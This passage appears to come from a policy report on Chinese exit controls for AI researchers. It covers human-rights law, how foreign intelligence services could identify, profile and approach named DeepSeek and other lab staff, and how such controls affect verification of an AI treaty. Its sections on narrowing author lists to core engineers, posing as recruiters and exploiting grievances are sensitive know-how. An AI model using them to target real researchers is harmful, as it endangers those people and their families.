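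The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, wrote in its General Comment 27 of 1999 that a state does not meet the test if it stops people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. The word "merely" leaves room for a ban that has a further reason, such as evidence that a particular engineer plans to sell a design. The committee also wanted laws to set precise criteria and authorities to give reasons. China has published no criteria for its approval list.

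The same comment criticised states that require a supporting statement from an employer or an exact description of the route, or that forbid relatives from travelling together. China's approval rule and its extension to executives' families look much like these practices. The American directive is also open to criticism because it requires an itinerary and an agency's consent, but an American can ignore a refusal and still leave the country.

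The European Court of Human Rights considered Russia's travel restrictions in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006). Bartik had worked for a state design bureau that developed missiles, and had agreed in writing not to travel abroad. He resigned in 1996 and wanted to visit his sick father in Germany, but the authorities refused him a passport for foreign travel until 2001. The court ruled that Russia had violated his right to leave the country. It accepted that protecting national security was a legitimate aim, but found that Russia had not explained how a complete travel ban served it, since Bartik could have passed on secrets without going abroad or meeting anyone in person.

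The judges also observed that the ban made more sense in Soviet times, when the state censored foreign mail and prevented unsupervised meetings with foreigners inside the country. Once Russians could write to and meet foreigners freely, a travel ban alone blocked only one of many ways to pass on a secret. The court reached the same result in *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), about a former officer who had served at the Baikonur space launch site, and in *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018). Russia had promised to abolish such restrictions on private travel when it joined the Council of Europe, the court's parent organisation, in 1996. It never abolished them, and it left the court's jurisdiction in September 2022.

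The court's reasoning is strong for a retired engineer who wants to visit a parent, but somewhat weaker for one still working on a secret project. A person who wants to betray a secret can do it by email, but many people who give secrets away never set out to, and foreign intelligence officers can reach them more easily abroad. The harm may also be permanent, since a government cannot take back a weapon design or the know-how behind an advanced AI model once a rival has it. States therefore have good reason to act before they can prove that anyone intends to leak.

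This argument supports briefings, contact reporting and limits on the riskiest trips by people who know the most. It gives much less support to a ban on all foreign travel or to rules for a spouse who knows no secrets. Taiwan's rule is easier to defend on this ground because it concerns the one government that threatens to take the island by force and lets engineers go almost anywhere else.

China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. Under the law of treaties, it should therefore not act to defeat the covenant's purpose, but it does not have to comply with each article. Russia and South Korea are parties. Taiwan cannot join UN treaties, but it wrote the covenant into its domestic law in 2009. An engineer in Hangzhou who is refused a trip cannot take the case to the Human Rights Committee. An American cannot either, because the United States ratified the covenant in 1992 without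 accepting individual complaints. American courts, however, have heard challenges to passport decisions since the 1950s.

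## What foreign intelligence can still learn about a closed-off AI workforce

Analysts can start identifying who builds China's AI models from the papers that describe them. DeepSeek's owner was holding some employees' passports by March 2025, and the approval rule applied to people at the company by May 2026, but DeepSeek kept naming its researchers in its papers. The controls have therefore hidden very little about who works there. They probably hide more about what those people are currently working on and how well it is going.

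### Careers traced from author lists

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, built career histories for the people behind DeepSeek's first five papers. They collected 223 names and looked them up in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications. It had profiles for 211 of them, with their papers and citations, and 201 of the profiles named at least one institution. They then used scripts to put each person's institutions in date order, which showed who had moved between countries and when.

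Of the 201 researchers, 111 had only ever had Chinese affiliations. Another 49 had at some point been affiliated with an American institution, most of them for one year. Together they had ties to 65 institutions in 26 states, where former supervisors or classmates may remember them.

An analyst can also work out which researchers matter most. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model lists 148 people in research and engineering separately from 30 data annotators and 17 business and compliance staff. The R1 paper labels 18 of its 194 contributors as core. Zegart and Johnston found 31 people on all five papers, and four of those were core contributors to both R1 and an earlier coding model. Anyone with internet access can narrow the 223 names to these four in an afternoon. South Korean companies worried that rivals would obtain this kind of list.

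LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4*, a summary of public accounts of the company's organisation, describes a research team of 100 or more people in three main groups, for model architecture, infrastructure and data. There is no rank between the researchers and Liang Wenfeng, who attends every team's meetings.

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by Johnston and Zegart. It added DeepSeek's papers on V3.2 (December 2025) and V4 (April 2026), which brought the number of authors to 356. Thirty-one people still appeared on every paper. The passport restrictions were more than a year old by then and had not led DeepSeek to stop crediting its staff.

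The average author had become harder to trace. Zegart and Johnston had affiliations for 90 percent of authors in 2025, but the update had them for only 76 percent. In the 2025 study, the authors who had a profile but no recorded institution had published very little and were probably junior. Many of the newcomers may be similar, since DeepSeek has preferred to hire new graduates and former interns. Someone who joins straight from university and publishes only alongside 200 colleagues leaves little evidence of what they are good at, which is much the same reason the hydrogen bomb designer Yu Min was hard to notice.

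### Mistaken identities

Some of the careers in the study probably belong to other people. Many Chinese researchers have the same name when it is written in the Latin alphabet, so a catalogue can easily merge their records. The American institutions that Zegart and Johnston connect with DeepSeek's authors include Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and a cancer centre in Texas. One member of the core group supposedly worked for the British arm of Pharmaron, a contract drug research company. Another author appears to have had ties to the University of Southern California from 2007, although most of DeepSeek's researchers were born around 2000, according to LabIndex. Even Liang Wenfeng's record shows him moving back and forth between China and the United States, while profiles usually describe a career spent in China.

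The update contains a further hint of this problem. In 2025, 14 of the 28 core members with known affiliations had never had one outside China. A year later, the number was ten of 31. It seems much more likely that the catalogue changed its matches than that several of DeepSeek's core researchers acquired foreign affiliations while the company was holding passports.

These errors hardly affect the list of names, which comes from DeepSeek itself. But they weaken the claim that its researchers were more experienced than the press had reported, because a young engineer who is wrongly credited with a professor's publications will look very accomplished. An intelligence service can correct many of the mistakes with visa records, but one that used the raw data might spend weeks investigating the wrong person, such as a children's doctor.

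Analysts can now apply the method to the whole field. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, from September 2026, used AI tools to trace more than 10,000 authors, 40 percent of the total, at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the most prestigious in AI. A sample from the 2019 conference included only 675. In 2025, 41 percent of the authors worked in China and 34 percent in the United States, compared with 27 percent and 46 percent in 2022. A government with a larger budget than a think tank's could presumably trace every author at every major conference.

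### Who still goes to conferences

Chinese engineers were still easy to meet abroad in the summer of 2026. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) opened in Seoul on 6 July, six weeks after Bloomberg reported the approval list. *ICML 2026现场直击*, a report by the Chinese technology site Leiphone, found Alibaba, ByteDance, Xiaomi, Tencent, Huawei and others competing there for recruits. The companies sent technical staff and authors as well as recruiters, and several gave dinners on the same evening. An intelligence officer posing as a promising job candidate would not have stood out.

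One of the speakers, Luo Fuli, was at a booth in South Korea. Luo leads the team behind Xiaomi's MiMo models, previously helped build DeepSeek's, and is among the 31 people on all of DeepSeek's first five papers. If Luo was on the approval list, officials must have agreed to the trip. If not, the list omitted an obvious candidate.

Leiphone's list of Chinese sponsors includes neither DeepSeek nor its owner High-Flyer, although several other trading funds were sponsors. This is only a weak sign that DeepSeek kept its people at home, because a company can send researchers without sponsoring the event.

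The number of Chinese researchers who attend these conferences is harder to find out. NeurIPS counted about 24,500 people at its San Diego venue in December 2025, but that total does not show where they came from. Most studies count authors instead. KrASIA, an Asian business news site, reported that Tsinghua University in Beijing was the top affiliation among authors of accepted papers, ahead of Google. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, citing The Economist, reported that half of "presenting researchers" had begun their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019. Even this figure may include authors who did not attend, because the conference had more than four authors for every paper and only one needs to go.

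The next NeurIPS opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris from 9 December (NeurIPS 2026). It is the first since the approval list and the new border rules, but low Chinese attendance would not by itself show their effect, because a dispute in March gave Chinese researchers another reason to stay away. The organisers announced that they would not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions, such as Huawei (The Standard, *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*). On 27 March they apologised for confusion over how far the policy went, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. The same day the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists, stopped funding trips to NeurIPS 2026 (CAST, *Statement*, 2026).

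Visas can also keep people away. Jiang reported in *NeurIPS, the ‘AI Olympics’, gets new hurdles in Canada* that some Chinese researchers could not get visas for the 2024 conference in Vancouver, even though Chinese participants made up a larger share than before. Physics Today also described visa problems for Chinese visitors to India. If fewer Chinese researchers come to Sydney, observers will not be able to attribute the whole drop to exit controls.

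### Whether the labs publish less

There is no sign so far that China's AI companies are pulling back from publishing research. DeepSeek named more people in print in 2026 than in 2025. Alibaba's divisions had more than 170 papers at ICML in Seoul, and Tencent had more than 50. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three cities where researchers increasingly shape the field.

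Almost all of this evidence is too old to show how companies reacted to the approval list. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, a month before Bloomberg's report, and researchers had submitted the ICML papers months before the report. A company that decided in June to publish less would show little visible change by December. The number of papers could also stay high while companies held back their most valuable results, as American physicists did with the measurements on carbon in 1940. An analyst should therefore watch for more specific changes, such as a new DeepSeek model whose paper has no author list or no longer identifies the core contributors.

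### The chance that someone talks

A project can stay secret even when names are published, as long as none of the people named reveals it. The risk of a leak depends on how many people know about the project and how often each of them has contact with foreigners. The probabilities in the following example are illustrative, because nobody outside a secret project knows the real ones.

Suppose that 200 people work on a project and that each has a 0.5 percent chance per year of exposing it through foreign contact. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one exposure in a given year is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63 percent. If travel and contact controls reduce each person's annual risk to 0.05 percent, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Over five years at this lower rate, the chance of at least one exposure is about 39 percent, so even very effective controls may only delay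 discovery.

The 200 people attend the same security briefings, ask the same office for permission and use the same messaging system, although the arithmetic treats each as deciding alone. If that office works well, it protects everyone at once, but a foreign service that recruits an official there can obtain all 200 itineraries and perhaps the reasons each person is on the list.

In a second invented example, the controls hold everyone's risk at 0.05 percent in nine years out of ten, but a shared failure raises it to 4.55 percent in the tenth. The average risk per person is still 0.5 percent, as in the first example, but the chance of at least one exposure in a given year falls from 63 percent to about 19 percent. The bad year, however, would produce about nine exposures. Shared controls can thus make leaks rarer but much worse when they happen. A government that has gone several years without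 a leak may conclude that its system is secure when the shared failure has not happened yet.

Workers also differ in how much they could give away. A data annotator who talks freely may reveal almost nothing, while one core engineer could describe the whole project. Controls on a few dozen well-chosen people might therefore protect most of the project's secrets, which is an argument for keeping the list of restricted workers short.

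### Absence from travel as a clue

A government that keeps a short list risks exposing the people on it, because foreign services can notice who has stopped travelling. Suppose, again as an illustration, that an analyst is watching 2,000 researchers and suspects that 5 percent of them, or 100, work in a covert program. Of those 100, 95 stop travelling abroad. Under narrow restrictions, only 20 percent of the other 1,900 stop, for ordinary reasons such as visas, children or lack of money. Under broad ones, 90 percent of the 1,900 stop.

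| Type of restriction | Covert staff who stop travelling | Others who stop travelling | Chance that someone who stopped is covert | Chance that someone who still travels is covert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 95 of 100 | 380 of 1,900 | 20% | 0.3% |
| Broad | 95 of 100 | 1,710 of 1,900 | 5.3% | 2.6% |

Under the narrow restriction, a researcher's absence raises the analyst's estimated chance that they are covert staff from 5 percent to 20 percent. Four out of five absent researchers are still innocent, so absence is only a reason to look further. The analyst can also rule out almost all the researchers who keep travelling. Under the broad ban, absence barely changes the estimate, because the covert staff are hidden among 1,710 other absent researchers.

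An analyst facing a broad ban would need a second clue. If 80 percent of the absent covert staff also stopped publishing, compared with 5 percent of the other absent researchers, a person who was both absent and no longer publishing would have about a 47 percent chance of being in the covert program. The travel ban would have achieved little on its own, because the halt in publishing would expose the same people. Georgy Flerov inferred an American bomb project from a halt in publishing alone.

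China's approval list began as a narrow measure based on each person's importance, according to the Bloomberg report in ThePrint. A foreign service that worked out who was on it would know whom the Chinese government values most. The names would also help an inspector decide whom to interview under a treaty. But the list does not identify covert staff. Most people on it probably work on commercial models available worldwide, so a researcher's absence would indicate importance more than secret work.

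The list also gives outsiders a weaker clue than the example suggests, because people on it can travel with permission. If officials approve most requests, important engineers will keep appearing at conferences and nobody abroad will know that they had to ask. Their absence is informative only if refusals are common or many people stop asking. The NeurIPS funding boycott could also keep unimportant researchers at home along with important ones. An analyst could partly correct for this by checking who also missed the Seoul conference, because the boycott applied only to NeurIPS.

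The controls have been broadening, and by September 2026 they covered chip executives and some families. If this continues, a person's absence from events abroad will reveal less about them. But a broad ban would take away what companies gain from travel. The companies that filled the exhibition hall in Seoul went there to recruit and present their work, which would be hard if 90 percent of their researchers had to stay at home. Beijing has so far accepted that some outsiders may guess which people it values, probably because hiding them properly would do too much harm to its own industry.

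### What travel controls leave open

Former employees are a source of information that exit controls hardly affect. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* relays a Chinese newspaper's finding that DeepSeek had lost core contributors to Tencent, ByteDance, Xiaomi and the self-driving company DeepRoute. Versions of DeepSeek's R1 paper mark contributors who have left with an asterisk, which helps readers identify them. There were six asterisks in January 2025, ten that September and five in January 2026. The drop may mean that some people returned, or only that the company edited the list. Everyone who moves takes knowledge of DeepSeek's methods to a new employer, whose staff may be freer to travel.

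Other acquaintances already live abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) tracked the 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019 to see whether Chinese researchers in the United States were going home. KrASIA reported that of the 100 who worked in the United States in 2019, 87 were still there. Many of them probably studied with people who now work in China's AI companies. Those who did could describe a former classmate's abilities and character, which would help an intelligence officer plan an approach. They are less likely to know what the classmate has been doing recently, unless the two still talk.

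Much of the recent news comes from the Chinese press. Insiders told AI Emergence, a publication of the business site 36Kr, that people at DeepSeek had disagreed about how to train V4 and had struggled to carry out some of Liang's demands. DeepSeek postponed training the model to generate images and other media mainly because it was short of computing power and cash. It became open to outside investment in mid-April 2026, partly to keep its best staff. A government might fear that engineers would reveal such details abroad, but people inside China gave them to a Chinese reporter. The sources were anonymous and may have been promoting their own side of a dispute, so an analyst would want confirmation.

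Foreigners can also visit the labs. Gwern's *'DeepSeek' directory*, an online reading list, includes a 2026 essay by the American AI researcher Nathan Lambert about a trip to talk to most of the leading labs in China. Hosts choose what visitors see, but visitors can still learn who answers the technical questions.

Few foreigners stay for long, however. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), republishing a New York Times report, found that China attracts few American AI researchers despite a new visa and generous grants. The Carnegie Endowment counts 30 researchers of Chinese origin working in the United States for every American researcher in China. Chinese labs therefore have few foreign staff who might go home and describe what they saw. The US government has also limited exchanges by restricting joint research with Chinese institutions,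 according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). American intelligence agencies may lose some useful contacts as a result.

China's outbound investment rules could remove another way for foreign intelligence services to reach AI staff. Alexander Yen notes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* that the rules, in force since July 2026, restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad or giving technical guidance across borders where this relates to prohibited exports. An engineer on a two-year posting forms friendships and habits that an intelligence service has time to study, so losing such postings could matter more to foreign services than losing conferences.

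Recruiting someone inside China is possible but dangerous, mainly for the person recruited. An officer can make the first approach online by posing as a recruiter, and engineers whom real companies are constantly trying to hire would have trouble telling the difference. Travel controls don't block such messages, though fear of the authorities may stop an engineer from answering.

Cyber espionage does not require meeting researchers. An intruder in a company's network could copy training logs, model designs, internal messages, the staff directory and perhaps travel requests. These would reveal much more about current work than a conversation with one engineer. Travel limits reduce the risk slightly, because foreign agents cannot get at a laptop in a hotel room if it stays in the office. But stolen files may be hard to understand without help from the people who wrote them, who can explain,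 for example, which failed experiments were important.

Foreign companies also learn about Chinese labs from activity on their own systems. In a 2026 report, Anthropic connected DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax with more than 16 million conversations from more than 24,000 fake accounts. Anthropic described these as attempts at distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Someone with access to the questions could infer which abilities a lab was trying to improve, even if none of its engineers had left China.

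Computing infrastructure is harder to hide than a person. Training a leading model takes large numbers of chips, and the buildings that hold them need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Analysts can combine these images with chip purchases to estimate the largest model a company could train, but they cannot tell from this what the company is using the computers for. American analysts had a similar difficulty with China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou in 1964.

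### Resentment as a source

Controls can also create informants. An engineer who has to ask permission for a family holiday, and cannot learn why officials refused it, has a new grievance against the state. Vladimir Pasechnik was unhappy at work long before he walked into the British embassy in Paris. Extending the controls to spouses and children gives more people a grievance, and an intelligence service looking for recruits would want to know who had missed a parent's funeral abroad or given up a place at a foreign university.

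There is no public case of a Chinese AI engineer spying because of a travel restriction, and such a case would probably stay secret for years. Some engineers may stay out of China to avoid the rule. Yen warns ambitious scientists that going back can mean losing the freedom to leave. Those who stay abroad remain within reach of foreign services, and in time they may know as much about the field as the people on the list.

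## What exit controls do to AI treaty checks that rely on people

Treaty inspectors have fewer ways around exit controls than intelligence services do, because inspectors work with the consent of the state they are checking. An intelligence service can recruit online or break into a company's network. No treaty limits the development of advanced AI yet, but researchers have published detailed proposals for verifying one. Many of these proposals would have inspectors question staff, protect whistleblowers or keep track of leading researchers. All three are harder in a country that controls whom its experts meet and when they can leave.

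### How much weight the proposals put on people

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, listed ten ways to detect unauthorised AI training or data centers. Of these, only whistleblowing and inspections of AI companies, which would include interviews, depended mainly on staff. They said a country could encourage whistleblowing without the other side's permission, but acknowledged that a determined state might physically or digitally block employees from contacting anyone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, first released in 2024, called whistleblowers and interviews "likely to be critical" if states needed checks soon. It rated both as feasible within a year, and secure location tracking built into chips as at least two years away.

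Baker and colleagues gave people a larger role in a 2025 plan with six layers of checks. A full version of any one layer is meant to be enough to verify an agreement. Three layers use devices inside AI chips or attached to them. The other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work, which need little new technology. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of these three unclear because a violator can rely on a small, loyal team.

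The most sceptical account is *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), from the University of Oxford's Martin School. They think interviews and whistleblowing can work where little is at stake, or in open fields such as academic research in open societies, but assume neither would work for armed forces or secret government projects. A state can keep witnesses away from inspectors, or give sensitive jobs only to people it trusts.

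Checks that rely on people matter more in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the training of AI models and ban research that would make AI more capable. Unlike chips, banned research may leave little for inspectors to count, so the draft suggests that the two countries interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

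In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms and ranks them informally by cost and benefit. Among the eight mechanisms for covert projects, whistleblowers rank first, ahead of two kinds of intelligence gathering, and interviews rank fourth. For companies that have declared themselves to inspectors, Scher prefers automated review of their code. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for finding hidden computing capacity. Six use satellites, five include whistleblower protections, four include human intelligence and interviews, and two include monitoring researchers' employment. People are a common part of these plans, but few authors would rely on them alone.

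### Declarations, interviews, whistleblowing and tracking

Exit controls affect staff declarations least because nobody has to travel to sign one. Scher suggests that five or more employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that their organisation is doing no banned research. American law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts in a similar way. Scher expects such statements to be cheap but useless against a highly competent violator.

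It is harder to check that a declared list of staff is complete. Baker and colleagues would compare the list with publication records and social media, test whether each person has the knowledge the job requires, and check whether the team is about the usual size. Inspectors can do all of this inside the country. Secrecy about names would do more damage than a travel ban, because inspectors could no longer compare the list with anything. A state could also send impostors, but each would be one more person who could reveal the deception.

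An interview requires the right person, a private room, and safety for that person afterwards. Exit bans and refused travel approvals prevent interviews abroad, but contact reporting and debriefing can compromise an interview anywhere. An engineer who must later tell an official what the inspector asked will answer much as if the official had been there. Even without such rules, the draft agreement gives up some privacy by letting the researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. The clause is presumably meant to protect researchers from foreign interrogators, but it would restore the official presence that made Iraqi scientists so guarded.

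Interviews in the researchers' own country can still be useful if inspectors ask many people about ordinary details, because people who do not know which answers are important have no reason to lie. An engineer who knows nothing about a violation may still know something that contradicts the company's declaration, such as how many chips the team used in March.

Whistleblowers need to know about a violation, reach someone the state cannot intercept and have somewhere safe to go. Exit bans, passport custody and approval rules stop them from getting to safety abroad. The draft agreement bans retaliation against whistleblowers and lists "restriction of movement" as one form of it. But an approval rule is hard to call retaliation if it already applied to an engineer two years before they spoke to an inspector. The draft also has states offer asylum, safe-conduct papers and secure transit to whistleblowers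 and their families. On a generous reading, this would oblige the whistleblower's own government to let them leave, but the wording is unclear.

Whistleblowing is risky even where people can leave the country. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and four of the 30 received death threats. At least 87 percent seemed to act partly for moral reasons, which is encouraging for a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe. But the sample contains only well-known people whose reports succeeded, and 73 percent of the cases occurred in the United States. The typical whistleblower in the sample was also a well-established employee in their mid-forties, whereas most of DeepSeek's researchers are in their twenties. The study cannot show how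 many people would speak up in a country that controls their passports.

China's reported controls would not cover some potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues list construction workers, maintenance and security staff, chip suppliers and finance clerks among the people who would know about an undeclared computing cluster. Few of them are likely to be on a list of engineers whom the state considers critical. An electrician who wired an undeclared cluster could therefore still travel abroad, unless the state added the builders of secret sites to the list.

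Tracking key experts means noticing when they change jobs or disappear. The draft agreement would also cover people who used to do restricted research or now work in a related field. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the top conferences, and tens of millions know the basics. A treaty body could plausibly follow 5,000 people. However, Harack and colleagues doubt that monitoring people is feasible, because a state can describe a declared team in detail and still be unable to prove that no other team exists.

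Travel controls deprive anyone tracking AI experts of conference sightings and visa records, but a treaty could require states to share employment records instead. An exit ban also narrows the search for a missing expert, who is almost certainly still in the country. The tracker then has to find out what the expert is doing, which usually means asking to meet.

An agreement could also require travel controls. Harack and colleagues include limits on location, travel and contact among the measures a state might use to show that it is managing its staff as agreed. A country that received sensitive AI knowledge from another might have to prove that its engineers were not taking it elsewhere. A state in a coalition against superintelligence could say that its approval list keeps experts from joining a laboratory in a country outside the treaty. That purpose is reasonable, and a treaty that abolished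 exit controls would defeat it.

### An engineer invited to Singapore

Suppose an agreement like the draft is in force, and an American inspector is interested in an engineer in Hangzhou who was a core contributor to two published models and then published no papers for a year. The inspector asks to meet in Singapore. The engineer, spouse and child all need approval to leave China, as Bloomberg reported for some executives' families.

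Several parties can prevent the interview. The engineer can decline, and the inspector will not know whether anyone dictated the answer. The employer can withhold the passport or say that a deadline makes travel impossible. The agency that approves trips can refuse or take months to reply, and if it agrees, another department can still order an exit ban. Officials must then decide whether the spouse and child can travel too, and they may let the engineer go but keep the child at home. Singapore could refuse a visa, and the treaty's technical body, which coordinates interviews, could decide that the request was unjustified.

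Most of these travel refusals would leave no evidence that an inspector could use. The reported approval rule has no published criteria, deadline or appeal, so the government could truthfully say for a year that it was still considering the request. Several offices could also delay the trip without any of them formally refusing it.

Even if the spouse and child travel too, other relatives remain within the state's reach, as they would have in Iraq. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can threaten loved ones privately, and no inspector can verify that it hasn't. The draft agreement also protects family members and close associates put at risk by a disclosure, but the treaty body can't act on a threat until somebody learns about it.

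Letting an engineer's family come along to an interview abroad is of limited use without an offer of asylum. An engineer who expects to return home knows the family will be within the state's reach again, and will speak with that in mind. But an offer of asylum makes the state much less willing to let any of them leave.

How much a refusal should raise the inspector's suspicion depends on how often an honest state would refuse. In the example below, which uses invented figures, the inspector initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the state is running a covert program.

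| Situation | Honest state refuses | Cheating state refuses | Suspicion after a refusal | Suspicion after consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to allow the trip | 60% | 90% | 14% | 3% |
| Treaty duty; cheats refuse as before | 5% | 90% | 67% | 1% |
| Treaty duty; cheats learn to send coached witnesses | 5% | 40% | 47% | 7% |

If a treaty doesn't require states to let their researchers travel to meet inspectors, a refusal is only weak evidence of cheating, because honest states often refuse too. They may want to protect trade secrets or prevent poaching. Harack and colleagues cite research by Gregory Koblentz that Saddam Hussein kept obstructing inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack him. A clear duty makes honest states less likely to refuse, so a refusal is more suspicious. It also encourages cheating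 states to let carefully prepared researchers travel, so the inspector learns less when a state consents.

Ten refusals are not ten separate pieces of evidence, because one official who dislikes foreign interviews could cause them all. It would be more revealing if a state let 19 members of a team travel and kept back the one who had stopped publishing, though that person might be ill or going through a divorce.

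### A duty to let people go

The interview and whistleblower articles of the draft agreement do not require a state to let an interviewee leave the country. Drafters could add this duty, and it would have to bind every office that can stop a trip. The state would have to return the interviewee's passport, approve the trip, suspend any exit ban for the journey, and do the same for the interviewee's relatives. The general right to leave a country is too weak to guarantee this because it allows exceptions for national security.

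A deadline would prevent a state from considering an interview request indefinitely. Under the draft agreement, a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours after another party requests a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit. In disputes, it must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Five days might also work for an interview, although visas could take longer.

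The most obvious loophole is criminal law, because a state could open an investigation into the engineer on the day the request arrived. No treaty is likely to make governments release every suspect. A more modest rule would require the state to show its evidence to the treaty body and allow a private interview in the country in the meantime.

Baker and colleagues describe two ways to respond when a state refuses to cooperate with a check. The treaty body could presume that the state has broken the main rules, or it could count the refusal as a procedural violation. Iraq's record is a strong argument for the second approach, which would let the treaty body order more monitoring or call for sanctions without having to declare that a secret project exists.

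Such a duty can bind only the state, since a democracy could hardly order a private engineer to fly to Singapore for questioning. A state could therefore use Iraq's excuse that the scientist did not want a private meeting. An inspector could test the excuse by having the engineer decline in person, near home, with no government official present.

If an interviewee's relatives travel only when the interviewee asks for them, the state can infer from the request that the interviewee may have something to reveal or may not come back. The treaty could instead make a family trip standard for everyone whom inspectors question abroad. That would be expensive, but the one person with a secret would not stand out from 50 others whose families also went. Harack and colleagues suggest permanent sanctuary for a whistleblower and family in a non-aligned third country. A government would probably find this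 a little easier to accept than losing an engineer to its main rival.

Several states have already taken in people with dangerous knowledge. The draft cites a 1949 American law that allowed up to a hundred defectors a year to settle with their families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists. These laws are useful precedents for a treaty lawyer, but a Chinese official would more likely see them as evidence that the United States uses asylum to recruit other countries' experts.

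### A register made early

A baseline register would record each expert's name, employer, field and role before controls tighten further, so that inspectors could later ask for a missing person by name.

Published author lists such as DeepSeek's already name some of the people a treaty register would cover. The register would also include people who never publish, such as the engineers who keep a computing cluster running.

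A register also goes out of date quickly in a field that hires many new graduates. If a fifth of the workforce were replaced each year, about half of current staff would be missing from the register after three years. States would have to update it, and a government with a covert program would leave its new recruits off. Inspectors could look for omissions by comparing the updates with university graduation lists, but a talented graduate missing from the register might really have gone into another field, such as banking.

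Paying experts is another way to keep track of them. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, gave former Soviet weapons researchers peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills to other countries. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for monitoring employment. An AI treaty that ended some people's careers might need a similar center. Its staff would have an ordinary reason to know where a scientist was and would notice a sudden resignation.

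### Talking to inspectors without leaving home

Exit controls obstruct interviews much less if inspectors travel to the engineers. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex already gives inspectors a right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Representatives of the inspected state attend these interviews and may object to questions they consider irrelevant. If the state refuses an interview or an answer, the inspectors can record the refusal in their report.

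This is much narrower than the right the Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq under Resolution 1441. It covers only a facility's staff, not any expert inspectors may want to question, and it doesn't provide for private meetings, meetings abroad or protection for relatives. But an exit ban can't block it, because nobody has to leave the building. It works well for checking whether a factory's records make sense, but it would do little to find an engineer who has left a known company for a site inspectors have never heard of.

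The Chemical Weapons Convention covers unknown sites through challenge inspections, which can take place anywhere on a member's territory and which the suspected state has no right to refuse. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council votes against it. No member has ever requested one. The draft AI agreement borrows the idea but requires the consensus of its own council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of itself. If an inspection goes ahead, officials may check people and vehicles leaving the site during the 24 hours before access begins, which could stop a state from secretly moving its researchers out.

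Baker and colleagues propose a more private way to hold interviews. Inspectors would secure a small building near the company's offices, and the company would have to send relevant employees there regularly. Every visit would last the same time, so that a long stay couldn't identify a whistleblower. The employee would use a computer to read the company's declarations about their own work, while a representative from each side watched the room but not the screen. The employee could tell the inspectors whether the declarations were true without handing over code or model files.

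The building helps people whom standard tools for anonymous communication do not, such as someone whose computer the state has already compromised or whose desk is under a camera. Those tools only protect messages on the internet. Regular visits to the building also give everyone an innocent reason to meet an inspector, which matters in a country where a single unexplained contact could end an engineer's career.

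Officials could still question everyone afterwards. The best defence is to collect so little from each visitor that questioning them would reveal nothing. Harack and colleagues imagine each person giving a single yes or no, which the inspectors would combine with many others before reporting a result. They acknowledge that a state could respond by threatening to punish the whole group if anyone answered yes. The state could also keep a secret project's staff away from the building, so the method is better suited to checking a known workforce than to finding a hidden one.

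Anonymous reporting channels would supplement the visits. Beri and Baker found that only 13 percent of the whistleblowers they studied reported anonymously, but they think this figure is low because famous cases tend to involve people with known names. Half of the sample first complained inside their own organisation. In a covert state project, that would mean telling the violator, so potential whistleblowers would need to know about the outside channel before they discovered a violation. They could learn about it in regular training for all staff, without having to ask.

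### Checking chips and data centers instead

Harack and colleagues would rather check machines than people. Accounting for every advanced AI chip is comparatively easy, while accounting for every person who could know a fact is extremely hard. A state can also pressure people by threatening their families. An inspector who walks through a data center sees little except the building, the hardware and the cables, whereas an engineer in an interview may reveal a great deal unrelated to the treaty.

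The equipment for checking compliance with an AI treaty is not ready yet. In 2025 Harack and colleagues estimated that a crash program could make a few key data centers verifiable in about a year, and that a more robust system covering more chips would take one to three years of intense work. Until then, a treaty would have to depend more on people. A government that already restricted its experts' travel would have an advantage during those years.

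Hardware checks also work badly for bans on research. According to a study Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the algorithmic improvements behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 AI chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. The draft agreement requires monitoring only of clusters larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A few engineers could therefore develop a new training method on chips that inspectors had no right to examine.

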